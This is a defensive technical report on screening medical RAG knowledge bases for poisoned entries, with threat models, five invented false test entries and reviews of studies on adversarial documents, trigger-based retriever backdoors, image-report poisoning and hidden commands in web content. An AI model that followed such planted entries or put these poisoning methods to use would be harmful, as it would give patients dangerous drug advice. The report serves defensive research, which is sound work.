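# Detecting poisoned entries in the medical knowledge bases that AI systems use

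## How a medical AI system uses its knowledge base, and how a false entry gets in

Many medical AI systems answer questions using a knowledge base, which is a collection of documents or records such as drug labels, clinical guidelines and journal abstracts. The system retrieves material from the knowledge base, and a language model writes an answer from it. A hospital or software firm can therefore update the advice by replacing a document, without retraining the model, but anyone else who can change the knowledge base can also change the advice. An entry is one unit of the knowledge base (a passage, an abstract, a drug record), and a poisoned entry is one that someone has planted or altered so that the system gives a wrong or harmful answer.

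There are two kinds of check for poisoned entries. A structured check extracts the claims in an entry and compares them with a trusted collection of medical facts. An embedding screen flags an entry whose numerical representation is unusual relative to those of other texts, without examining the entry's claims. What each can catch depends on how the system fetches and uses its entries, so it helps to follow one ordinary question from start to finish.

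### One question, step by step

A patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, asks: "My doctor gave me clarithromycin for a chest infection. Can I take it with my simvastatin?"

The right answer is no. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves an official label for each prescription drug. The simvastatin label, *ZOCOR (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, revised in August 2023, rules out combining the drug with strong inhibitors of CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks simvastatin down, and lists clarithromycin as an example. Blocking the enzyme makes simvastatin build up in the body, which raises the risk of muscle damage, including rhabdomyolysis, a severe form that can injure the kidneys and has in rare cases killed patients. Under the label, a patient who cannot avoid clarithromycin should suspend simvastatin until the antibiotic course ends.

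A language model may or may not have absorbed this in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design in which the model receives entries fetched for the question and answers from them. The system first converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. It has already done the same for every entry in the store. It then measures how close each entry lies to the question, usually by cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two lists of numbers point:

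$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question is (3, 4) and the entry with the true simvastatin warning is (4, 3). The products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. An entry about hay fever at (4, −3) scores 12 − 12 = 0, so the system doesn't select it. Now someone adds an entry saying that the two drugs are safe together, and its embedding is (5, 12). The products add up to 63 and the lengths multiply to 65, so the similarity is about 0.97, and the false entry ranks above the true one. These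 numbers are made up, but real systems have this weakness because closeness mostly reflects what a text is about, and a warning and its reversal are about the same thing.

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG systems and defences against them, write the whole process in one line:

$$y = F(q, R(q, D), P)$$

Here *q* is the question, *D* is the store, and *R* is the retriever, which returns the *k* entries closest to the question. *P* is the standing instruction to the model, *F* is the model, and *y* is the answer that the patient reads. No term in the formula represents whether an entry is true. Unless someone adds a check, the model gets whatever *R* returns. It often gets both the true warning and the false reassurance, and researchers have to measure how often its answer then follows the false one.

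### What the store holds

Some of the most safety-critical knowledge bases begin as tables rather than articles. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (Bang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype built on South Korea's Drug Utilization Review tables, which are official safety data used to warn prescribers and pharmacists of contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take a drug). Each row gives a drug's name, ingredients and manufacturer, with an explanatory note. Rows on children add an age limit, and rows on pregnancy add a grade of severity.

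The team turned each restriction into a short passage, computed its embedding and loaded it into a vector database, software that finds nearby embeddings quickly. For every question, the system runs two searches, one by cosine similarity and one by keyword. It merges the results, reorders them by relevance, and passes the best to GPT-4o mini, the language model that writes the answer. One sample question is whether a patient can take two Korean brands, Clocin and Simvatin, together. The reference answer is no, because of the risk of muscle damage and rhabdomyolysis.

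So this system stores the same fact twice, once as a row in a table and once as a passage with an embedding. Tampering with the table before the conversion also changes the passages, but tampering with the vector database doesn't change the table. An auditor who checks only the table will miss the second kind.

The prototype's store contains only contraindications, so when a search finds nothing relevant, the system answers that no contraindication applies. In a test with 50 drug pairs that patients should not combine, it wrongly cleared 21, which Bang and colleagues attribute mainly to failed retrieval. (The paper gives two accuracy figures for interaction questions, 0.89 in the abstract and 0.79 in the results; the 21 misses fit the lower one.) Nobody had attacked this store, but an attacker who removed a row would produce the same unqualified all-clear as a failed search.

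A structured record is close to a triple, a form that a computer can check directly. A triple states a fact as subject, relation and object, such as "clarithromycin, interacts with, simvastatin". A screener checks entries against a reference graph, which is a trusted collection of triples linked by the members they share. For example, "clarithromycin, inhibits, CYP3A4" and "CYP3A4, breaks down, simvastatin" both contain CYP3A4, so a program can follow the links from one drug to the other and find why they interact. An entry that says the two drugs are safe together contradicts the graph.

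Triples can also leave out important conditions, such as dose limits. "Amlodipine, interacts with, simvastatin" is true, but under the FDA label, patients can take both as long as the simvastatin dose is no more than 20 mg a day. A screener that treated every interaction as a prohibition would flag sound advice about amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug.

The reference graph and the knowledge base serve different purposes, even where both come from the same regulator. The system uses the knowledge base to answer questions, and the screener checks its entries against the reference graph. If one file serves as both, the screener compares any error with itself and so misses it.

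### Poisoning the store and poisoning the model

"Data poisoning" also has an older meaning, in which an attacker slips false or malicious text into the material a model learns from. Alber and colleagues did this experimentally with medical misinformation in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides threats to clinical language models into those that arise before deployment and those that arise after it, and poisoned training data belongs to the first group. In the formula above, poisoning the training data changes *F*, the model, while poisoning the store changes *D* and leaves *F* as it was.

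Deleting a poisoned entry stops the system from fetching it, but a poisoned model has no entry to delete. Goh and colleagues cite research from Anthropic, an AI developer, in which a model's hidden behaviours survived the usual safety training. Even a perfect screen of the knowledge base will not detect a corrupted model or retriever. Tran and colleagues describe how an attacker can train the retriever to fetch chosen entries in response to a particular trigger phrase.

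They also describe a more borderline case, in which the attacker leaves the models alone and plants entries that the system retrieves only when a question contains a trigger. These still count as poisoned entries, and a screener can in principle find them by inspecting the store. Ordinary test questions lack the trigger and will not retrieve them, so a hospital cannot screen its store just by asking the system questions.

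The term "data poisoning" can be ambiguous in a supplier's security documents. Goh and colleagues define it to cover data used in pretraining, fine-tuning "or embedding", and embedding data can be read as including a RAG store. A supplier that says it has "addressed data poisoning" may mean in the model, the store or both, and the buyer should ask which.

### How false entries arrive

The most reputable route for a false entry is the open literature. Researchers invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", to find out whether AI systems would recognise it as fake. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes the supposed symptoms as sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling it a real if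 rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions about eyelid colour that didn't mention bixonimania. A chatbot can pick up text about a fake disease in training or by searching the web when the question is asked, and the user cannot easily tell which.

The hoax also reached the peer-reviewed literature, which is more troubling for anyone who maintains a medical knowledge base than its effect on chatbots. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing site, reports that three researchers cited the hoax preprints as genuine sources in a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. A knowledge base that accepted only peer-reviewed articles would have let that paper in, and the retraction would not have removed copies that had already been downloaded.

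Web pages are a less reputable route into the knowledge base but a more open one, since anybody can publish them. They can carry instructions as well as false facts. Goh and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers embedded commands in web content and emails, and applications that read the text followed the commands. A hidden command can enter the same way as a false medical claim, but it is a different problem because it may contain no claim to check.

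Users and automated pipelines contribute entries too. Staff upload protocols, and record systems import notes from other hospitals. Goh and colleagues name imported clinical notes as a place where someone could embed malicious text. Conversion scripts are also a risk. The step that turns table rows into passages, as in the Korean prototype, processes every entry in the store, so one faulty or altered script could change thousands of entries while leaving each one neatly formatted.

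A compromised account is worse in one respect, because the false entry appears under the name of an authorized user, and a rule that accepts entries based on their author will accept it. The account could also belong to an AI agent. Goh and colleagues warn that an attacker could prompt agents with wider permissions than their task requires into altering patient records. They recommend giving agents only the permissions they need and having a clinician approve consequential changes, such as an update to a medication list.

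An honest mistake is not a poisoned entry, because nobody planted it to mislead, but it can do a patient the same harm. For example, arthritis patients take methotrexate, a drug also used for psoriasis and some cancers, once a week. FDA's *METHOTREXATE tablets, for oral use*, revised in May 2026, has a boxed warning (the most prominent kind) that accidental daily use has killed patients, and it identifies daily use of a weekly prescription as the most common form of the fatal errors. People make this mistake on prescriptions and at home, and someone could just as easily make it while typing up a guideline.

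Guidance that was correct when written can become wrong as it ages. An older simvastatin label, archived on the web as *RxNorm Names*, describes an 80 mg tablet and lists pregnancy as a contraindication. By the 2023 revision, the manufacturer had withdrawn the 80 mg strength, and the label no longer listed pregnancy as a contraindication. It instead advised stopping the drug when pregnancy is recognised, or else weighing the individual patient's needs. A knowledge base that holds both versions contains two official texts that disagree, even though nobody has attacked it.

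New drugs create the opposite kind of gap. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists pritelivir (Hovilpri) as approved on 9 October 2026. A knowledge base last updated in September may contain nothing about it, so the first entry someone adds would have no competing entries when a user asks about the drug.

### Five example entries

The five entries below are invented test cases used in the rest of this report. Each is false or defective in a different way. The right-hand column gives the official position.

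| Entry | What it contains | What the official source gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reversed warning | "Patients taking simvastatin can safely take clarithromycin." | Contraindicated; suspend simvastatin during the antibiotic course (FDA simvastatin label) |
| 2. Daily methotrexate | "For rheumatoid arthritis, start methotrexate at 7.5 mg once daily." | 7.5 mg once weekly (FDA methotrexate label) |
| 3. Invented benefit | "Pritelivir prevents shingles in people with weakened immune systems." | Approved to treat herpes simplex lesions of the skin and mucous membranes in adults with weakened immune systems, after other therapies have failed (FDA approvals list) |
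| 4. Deleted contraindication | A simvastatin record, correct in every line, from which "acute liver failure or decompensated cirrhosis" has vanished | Both conditions are contraindications (FDA simvastatin label) |
| 5. Planted question | A passage that opens "What should I do if I miss a dose of simvastatin?" and continues as an advertisement for a herbal cleanse | Take the missed dose as soon as possible; do not double the next one (FDA simvastatin label) |

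Entry 1 is the simplest case because it directly contradicts a well-documented fact. Entry 2 looks just as simple but is harder to check, because the right frequency depends on the disease. The same FDA label lists 2.5 mg two to four times a week as part of a combination treatment for some lymphomas, and a twice-weekly schedule in one regimen for mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin. A check based only on the rule that methotrexate is taken weekly would flag correct entries about these schedules along with the false one.

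Entry 3 is hard to check because there may be nothing to compare it with. Shingles comes from a different virus, and the approval does not cover it. But a reference graph compiled before October 2026 may not contain pritelivir at all, and even if an up-to-date graph lacks the claim, that does not refute it. True news about a new drug looks much the same at first, since pritelivir's real benefit would also once have been missing from every reference. dpa-AFX's *FDA Drug Approvals In October 2026* (2026) reports that in the main trial, of 101 adults, lesions healed completely by day 28 in 63% of those on pritelivir, against 34% of those on the treatment their investigators chose.

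Entry 4 is harmful because a line has been deleted from it. The remaining sentences are all true, so every claim that a program extracts from them will agree with the label. A missing line is not suspicious in itself, since the contraindication for pregnancy was legitimately removed from the real simvastatin label. To tell the two deletions apart, a screener needs to know what the record should contain today.

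Entry 5 is mostly about something other than medicine. Its first sentence matches a question that patients often ask, so both similarity and keyword searches are likely to retrieve it. The rest is what the attacker wants the model to read. Tran and colleagues describe poisoned passages built this way, with one segment for the retriever and one for the model. A structured check may find no drug relationship in the entry to test. An embedding screen has more evidence to use, because the passage is close to a common question in the embedding space while most of its text is about something else.

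## Deciding which false entries to defend against

A threat model is a short written account of who might plant false entries, what they could change, and what harm would follow. Without one, a screener tends to build the easiest checks. To write one for a medical knowledge base, the screener has to determine who can add or edit entries, whether those people know what users will ask, how many entries they control, and which wrong answers would hurt patients most.

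### Writing a threat model

A hypothetical hospital has an AI pharmacy assistant that answers from FDA labels, the hospital's own protocols, and journal abstracts that a program imports every night. A first draft of the hospital's threat model might look like this.

| Who | What they could change | What they know about users' questions | How many entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who publishes papers | Imported abstracts only | Can guess the common ones | A few |
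| Someone with a stolen staff account | Local protocols | Can put questions to the system and read the answers | Dozens, until a colleague notices |
| A contractor who maintains the conversion script | Every entry | May have the full log of questions | All of them |
| An AI agent that follows a hidden command | Whatever its permissions allow | Depends on who wrote the command | Depends on its permissions |

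The first column should be based on the system's actual permissions, because job titles don't reliably show who can write to a database. It should also include people who can delete data, since an attacker can create entry 4 (the simvastatin record with a missing contraindication) just by deleting data. If the hospital builds its reference graph automatically from published papers, the outsider in the first row may be able to influence the graph too.

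Researchers often debate whether an attacker could know the questions in advance, but this matters less for drug information because people ask about drugs in predictable ways. Anyone can guess that patients will ask whether they can take simvastatin with an antibiotic, and an attacker needs no more knowledge than that to write entry 5. A hospital should assume that attackers know the common questions, though they may not know the rare ones.

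Comparing the number of false entries with the size of the whole store can mislead the hospital. Suppose the store holds 10,000 entries and the system passes five to the language model for each question. Three false entries about simvastatin are 0.03% of the store, but they could fill three of the five places when somebody asks about simvastatin. A more useful comparison is between the number of false entries an attacker could get in front of the model for one question and the number of sound entries that would compete with them. For a new drug such as pritelivir, which may have few sound entries, one false entry could be enough.

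A pharmacist or clinician should rank the wrong answers by harm. Daily methotrexate belongs near the top because the error has killed people. An invented eye condition that sends someone to an optician belongs much lower. The ranking also depends on who will read the answer, since a pharmacist who sees "once daily" next to methotrexate will probably question it, while a patient may follow the instruction. The list should also include false warnings, which can frighten people off drugs they need.

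### Sorting false entries by what is wrong with them

The hospital also needs to know what kinds of error to look for, because the threat model describes people and the checks examine text. Each of the five example entries represents one kind of error.

| What is wrong | Example | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | 1. Simvastatin is safe with clarithromycin | A reference graph that contains the true relation |
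| Changed number | 2. Methotrexate 7.5 mg once daily | A table of doses and frequencies for each disease |
| Unsupported new claim | 3. Pritelivir prevents shingles | A rule for claims that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts |
| Omission | 4. Liver contraindications missing | A list of what a complete record must contain |
| Irrelevant planted text | 5. Common question followed by an advertisement | A measure of whether the text belongs with its apparent subject |

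A program can extract a reversed relation or a changed number from an entry and compare it with a trusted value. The two kinds of change still need separate checks, because entry 2 is consistent with a graph that records only "methotrexate, treats, rheumatoid arthritis". The reference also has to include the dose and frequency.

An unsupported new claim such as entry 3 may match nothing in the reference. Rejecting every unmatched claim would keep out most news about new drugs, so somebody at the hospital has to review these claims or require a source for them.

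To find an omission, such as a missing contraindication, a program must look for each required item from the reference in the entry. For the other errors, it does the reverse and looks for each of the entry's claims in the reference. Checking for omissions only makes sense for entries that are supposed to be complete, such as drug records. A journal abstract about simvastatin and cholesterol isn't expected to list liver failure as a contraindication.

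In practice, a false entry can combine several errors. A planted article might reverse a relation, invent a trial to support the reversed claim, and leave out a warning. The screener needs to catch only one of these errors to flag the article, but repairing the article would require finding all of them.

Some errors also fall outside the table because whether the entry is true depends on a particular patient. If someone changes "acute" to "chronic" in the report attached to a chest X-ray, checking the report against a reference graph can't expose the change, since both words are medically possible. Only the image, or a clinician who looks at it, can show which word is right.

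### How a false document changes an answer

The case for screening depends on whether language models follow false entries despite the medicine they learned in training. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, using health questions that have an accepted answer, such as whether a treatment works. The questions came from the 2020 and 2021 health misinformation tracks of TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems. Human assessors had already labelled web documents for each question as helpful or harmful. The team added false documents that a language model had generated in earlier work.

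In this simulation, the researchers skipped the search step and gave documents directly to the model. They then used a second model to judge whether the answer had the right stance. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, answered correctly when the question was neutrally worded.

| What GPT-4.1 received | General health (27 questions) | COVID-19 (22 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 88.9% | 86.3% |
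| One helpful document | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| One harmful web document written by people | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| One helpful document with its facts inverted | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| One document written from scratch for the wrong answer | 4.4% | 19.2% |

GPT-4.1 usually answered the general health questions correctly without a false document, but incorrectly when given one. The other five models did the same. When the false document was written from scratch, none of the six models answered more than 5% of these questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered only 2.6% correctly. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be more resistant, but an operator would have to test that.

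The ordinary harmful documents deserve as much attention as the generated ones. The people who wrote them were not targeting an AI system, yet their pages cut accuracy on general health questions by more than half. A knowledge base that imports web pages has this problem even if no one attacks it.

The difference between the last two rows also affects what a screener should practise on. Inverting the facts in a sound document creates something close to entry 1, while a document written from scratch can build a whole case for the false conclusion. A detector tested only on documents with inverted facts has not been tested on the more damaging kind, those written from scratch. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that these are more fluent and persuasive because no existing text constrains them.

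Answers about COVID-19 held up better throughout. The researchers suspect that developers trained their models harder against pandemic misinformation, though the experiment could not test this. If they are right, models will be weakest on subjects that attracted little public debate, which include most drug interactions.

A real system normally passes several entries to the model, so tests that mix helpful and false documents are closer to practice. In one test, GPT-4.1 received a helpful document together with one written from scratch to support the wrong answer, and the user's wording already leaned towards the truth. Accuracy on general health questions rose from 1.7% with the false document alone to 39.1% when the helpful document came first and 45.0% when it came second, so the model was still wrong more than half the time. The paper's abstract states that helpful evidence can preserve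 robustness, which overstates the result for a one-to-one mixture.

The balance of helpful and false passages mattered much more than their order. When eight of ten passages were helpful and two were false, GPT-4.1 often got every question right. When two were helpful and eight were written from scratch to support the wrong answer, its accuracy on general health questions fell to 4.35%, even with favourable wording. The percentages move in steps that fit a test of about 23 questions, so 4.35% is probably one correct answer. The effect is clear, but the test seems too small for the exact figures to serve as a safety margin.

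A screening check that misses some poisoned entries can still protect the answer if enough sound entries remain to outnumber them. This helps little when the store holds only one or two entries on a subject.

Amirshahi and colleagues also let a ranking program choose the ten passages. About 94% of its choices for the general health questions were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of neutral questions correctly. The collection held six generated documents for every helpful one, and roughly 77% of its documents were adversarial before ranking, so the 13.0% cannot serve as an estimate for a hospital's knowledge base. However, the ranking step failed to push the false passages down, as they made up a larger share of the passages it chose than of the collection.

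The user's wording can lower accuracy even without a false document. GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions fell from 88.9% to 66.7% when the question assumed the wrong answer, for example with a claim that a doctor had recommended a treatment that does not work. Adding one helpful document raised it to 93.0%. Patients often ask questions this way, so losing a sound entry, through deletion or because false entries crowd it out, would hurt them more than tests with neutral questions suggest.

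### Attackers who cannot see the questions

An attacker must first get the system to fetch the false documents, and handing documents directly to the model skips this step. Xian and colleagues have attacked this step in medical text stores, and two other teams have studied it in stores of medical images. In an image store, each entry pairs a picture, such as a chest X-ray, with a written report. The system looks for stored entries similar to the new case and gives them to a model that can read both pictures and text.

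Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assumed an attacker who never sees a user's question but has a sample of similar data. Different people's chest X-rays look much alike, so a sample reveals which patterns are common. The attacker slightly alters a few images so that the system treats them as close matches for many new cases, and rewrites the attached reports. The team planted 40 such entries in each simulated knowledge base, under 1% of the total.

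The rewritten reports shifted the severity of a finding, replaced the diagnosis with a plausible alternative, or changed the advice, for instance from an immediate scan to a follow-up in six months. They contained no glaring mistakes, because models tend to correct those. A few of the changes would look like changed numbers to a screener, but most are specific to the patient, and no reference graph can show whether they are true.

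Across all the tasks, performance fell by an average of 8.78% compared with a clean store (the paper does not specify whether these are percentage points). This average understates the effect of fetching a poisoned entry because it includes every question for which the system never fetched one. When GPT-5 classified images of colorectal tissue using one of the retrievers, its score fell from 92.02% to 77.35%. On the questions where the system fetched a poisoned entry, the score was zero. Yang and colleagues rescaled these scores so that zero means no better than guessing.

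The size of the loss varied widely. On true-or-false questions about one set of X-rays, the same model and retriever fell only from 93.90% to 91.96%. The system also fetched just one entry per question in these tests, so when it fetched a poisoned entry, there were no sound ones to outweigh it. Fetching five would make sound entries more likely to outweigh a poisoned one, but would also make a poisoned one more likely to appear.

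The main result for the threat model is that an attacker does not need to see the questions users ask. Simple filters that removed unusual clusters of images or reports, or pairs whose image and text did not match, barely reduced how often the system fetched the poisoned entries. If the attacker has seen enough ordinary entries, a hospital cannot assume that a planted one will look out of place.

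*How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a different weakness, which is that some knowledge bases accept contributions. Its attack framework, MedThreatRAG, simulates a system that takes periodic updates from users or automated pipelines. The attacker submits false pairs of images and reports as updates. Some of the methods also use access to the retriever, which an ordinary contributor would not have.

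The team measured F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positive cases it finds. LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model, scored as follows on questions about a public set of chest X-rays.

| Setting | F1 |
|---|---|
| No knowledge base | 58.00 |
| Clean knowledge base | 79.02 |
| False images, 35% setting | 67.17 |
| False reports, 35% setting | 53.73 |
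| False images and reports together, 35% setting | 51.36 |

With false reports in the store, the model did worse than with no store. False images alone did less damage, so a screener with limited time should read the reports first. Qwen-VL, a general-purpose model, still did better with a poisoned store than without one, however. On the same X-rays, it scored 72.46 with a clean store, 57.35 under the combined attack, and 53.63 with no store.

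Zuo and colleagues do not say what the 35% is a share of. If it means that more than a third of the store was false, few outsiders could achieve that through a contribution form. Zuo and colleagues conclude that even a single planted entry can steer the output, but their tables cover only the 15% and 35% settings. Their results are good evidence that large numbers of false entries submitted through an open contribution route can do serious harm, but they tell us little about how much harm one would do.

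### False claims in clinical language

An attacker also chooses how to write the false entry. Omar, Sorin and colleagues examined the effect of style in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Mount Sinai, which led the work, says in its release *Can Medical AI Lie?* that the team used three kinds of material: real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked. In one altered summary, the fabricated recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted it.

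Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports that models failed on about 46% of false claims in formal clinical language and about 9% of those in casual, Reddit-style language. *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, a Reuters story on the site of the Philippine broadcaster DZRH, gives failure rates of almost 47% for hospital notes and roughly 32% overall. Mount Sinai says the study covered nine models and over a million prompts, but Live Science and a text from *The Lancet* on the University of Nebraska Medical Center site both give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

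The gap between 46% and 9% could come from the clinical wording, from differences in the claims themselves, or from both. Live Science describes the "exact same claim" in two styles, but the release describes altered hospital notes and Reddit myths as separate materials, so the claims probably differed. A well-known internet myth may be easier to reject than a plausible line in a discharge summary, whatever the wording.

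The false claims were also in the prompts, not retrieved from a knowledge base. The finding is still a concern for hospital knowledge bases, because almost all their entries use clinical language. If models are more likely to reject false claims written in casual language, that will seldom help there.

Persuasive phrasing is no better as a warning sign. Omar told Live Science that models were less likely to accept a claim when it carried a senior clinician's endorsement. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, another summary of the study, lists appeals to authority among the few framings that increased acceptance in the pooled results. Until someone resolves that disagreement, a screener should check the claim itself, regardless of its tone.

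### Events outside the laboratory

The three retrieval papers used simulated systems, and the *Lancet Digital Health* team built its own prompts. The bixonimania hoax, however, reached real chatbots and a real journal.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, led the experiment. The Quint's *AI Chatbots Repeat Misinformation When Trained on False Content, Study Finds* reports that her team uploaded two preprints under the name of a nonexistent researcher, with an AI-generated photograph of him. The team left plenty of clues for human readers. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* reports that the preprints listed their funder as "the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad". Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* notes that both preprints have since been removed.

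Bixonimania is an unsupported new claim, so a reference graph could not have contradicted it. Checking the source would have worked better, because neither the author nor the funder existed. The *Cureus* paper that cited the preprints would have been harder to catch, because its authors were real.

The experiment cannot show how often planted text gets that far, because the team followed one claim and had no comparison. The team also did not plant anything in a clinical knowledge base.

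None of these works documents a deliberate attack on a clinical knowledge base in use. They were experiments and benchmarks, not surveys of incidents, so such an attack may have happened without appearing in them. A hospital might also fail to recognise one, because a wrong answer caused by a planted entry looks like any other chatbot error until somebody inspects the entries behind it.

### Choosing what to defend first

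The invented hospital should first defend against reversed relations and changed numbers for its most dangerous drugs, whoever might plant them. The harm is severe, one false document can overturn an answer that the model would otherwise get right, and the hospital can check these entries against trusted values. At this stage, a list of perhaps 50 drugs chosen by the pharmacists is more useful than thin coverage of the whole formulary.

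New claims are the next priority, especially those about drugs with few entries in the store, because there won't be enough correct entries to outweigh a false one. This is urgent because any outsider who can publish an abstract can get it into the nightly import. The hospital could hold abstracts with such claims for review and let through those on well-covered subjects once they pass the first set of checks.

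To detect omissions, the hospital needs a complete and current record for each drug on the list, so it might begin with contraindications and add other fields later. Planted irrelevant text ranks lower for harm in this example, since an advertisement for a herbal cleanse is less dangerous than daily methotrexate. It would rank higher if the assistant could act on instructions, for instance by changing a medication list. The hospital has no image store, so it can leave out image attacks and record that decision for whoever later adds an image store.

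The contractor in the third row, who can rewrite every entry, may also be able to alter the reference or switch off the screening program. Checking the text of entries won't prevent that. The hospital needs separate permissions for the knowledge base, the reference and the screening program, so that no one person can change all three.

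## Choosing and protecting the reference for drug and disease relationships

The invented hospital has decided to check first for reversed relations and changed numbers in the entries for about 50 dangerous drugs. It now needs trusted values to compare the entries with, and no single source has all of them. Some sources list interactions without doses, some give doses only in prose, and some add new claims that nobody has read.

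### What the candidates contain

Curated databases hold interactions that people have collected and edited. Researchers mostly use DrugBank, a Canadian database of drugs and how they work. Clinicians are more likely to consult a commercial product, such as Micromedex or Lexicomp, or a national reference, such as the British National Formulary (BNF) or the Thesaurus published by the French medicines regulator, ANSM. Terminologies such as the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) and RxNorm, both from the US National Library of Medicine, mainly record which names mean the same thing. A hospital could also use a graph that a program extracted from published papers.

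The details of the French and commercial references below come from two comparisons of interaction databases, *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) and *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026).

| Reference | Relations it holds | Who maintains it | How often it changes | Dose, severity and patient conditions |
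|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugBank | Drug interactions; each drug's targets and enzymes | The DrugBank project | Four new version numbers between January 2022 and January 2025 | Severity classes, but few figures for the size of an effect |
| FDA labels | One drug's uses, doses, contraindications and interactions | The manufacturer, with FDA approval | At each label revision | All three, mostly in prose |
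| French Thesaurus | Interactions between drugs and drug classes | ANSM | Yearly | Four severity levels, with advice on management |
| Micromedex, Lexicomp | Drug interactions | Commercial publishers | Regularly | Severity, strength of evidence, and advice that includes dose changes |
| UMLS, RxNorm | Names, ingredients and drug classes | US National Library of Medicine | Dated releases | RxNorm lists product strengths, not recommended doses |
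| Graph extracted from papers | Any link a program finds between drugs, diseases and genes | Usually a research team | Whenever the program processes new papers | Usually none |

DrugBank is large and easy for a program to read. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that predict drug interactions, counts 17,430 drug entries and about 1.43 million interactions in the January 2025 release. Each interaction comes with a standard sentence, for example that lovastatin may slow the excretion of metformin. *An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2025) notes that DrugBank generally lacks figures for the size of an effect. Interaction records like these can expose the false claim in entry 1 that simvastatin is safe with clarithromycin, but not the wrong frequency in entry 2 (daily methotrexate).

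For entry 2, the hospital needs the FDA label, which gives the dose, frequency and disease together. Someone has to turn that prose into a table, which is manageable for 50 drugs, but the conversion can lose conditions that the source records. For example, some interactions in the study by Kontsioti and colleagues had several severity ratings, depending on dose or route, and the team kept only the highest. That was reasonable for comparing databases, but a screener who did the same could no longer distinguish amlodipine with 20 mg of simvastatin, which the label allows, from amlodipine with 40 mg.

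A screener needs a terminology to match drug names before making any of these comparisons, because an entry may use "Zocor" where the reference uses "simvastatin". Matching names also loses data. In *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider (2015) matched drug names to RxNorm before comparing DrugBank with NDF-RT, a drug file from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had to discard 1,379 of NDF-RT's 10,831 interactions because at least one drug in each had no current match. A screener should count such losses, because the finished reference doesn't show them.

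Research teams have also merged many sources into single graphs. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026), a survey of medical graphs, describes PrimeKG, which combines 20 curated sources, and SPOKE, which combines 41 databases. These graphs cover diseases and genes as well as drugs, so they can be used to check claims that an interaction database doesn't cover. But a merged graph may contain old data. PharmKG, another graph in the survey, includes the side-effect database SIDER, which was last updated in October 2015, according to *Comprehensive evaluation of deep and graph learning on drug-drug interactions prediction* (2023).

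### How far interaction databases agree

Several teams have compared three interaction databases by counting the drug pairs that appear in one, two or all of them. Kontsioti and colleagues compared whole databases, using data from 2018 and 2019. Shareef and colleagues looked up the drug combinations in 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* did the same for drugs taken by patients with the disease.

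| Comparison | Databases | Pairs found | In one database only | In all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kontsioti and colleagues, all drugs | BNF, French Thesaurus, Micromedex | 121,351 | 78% | 5.7% |
| The same, only drugs that all three cover | BNF, French Thesaurus, Micromedex | 44,719 | 56% | 15.6% |
| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 69.9% | 9.4% |
| Multiple sclerosis study | Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 53% (calculated from the study's totals) | 18.9% |

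These figures mostly reflect pairs that one database includes and another leaves out. They do not show that the same pair is listed as dangerous in one database and safe in another. Some of the gap exists because the databases cover different drugs, as the second row shows. Kontsioti and colleagues also found that interactions rated critical were more likely to appear in several databases, which is encouraging for a hospital that starts with its most dangerous drugs.

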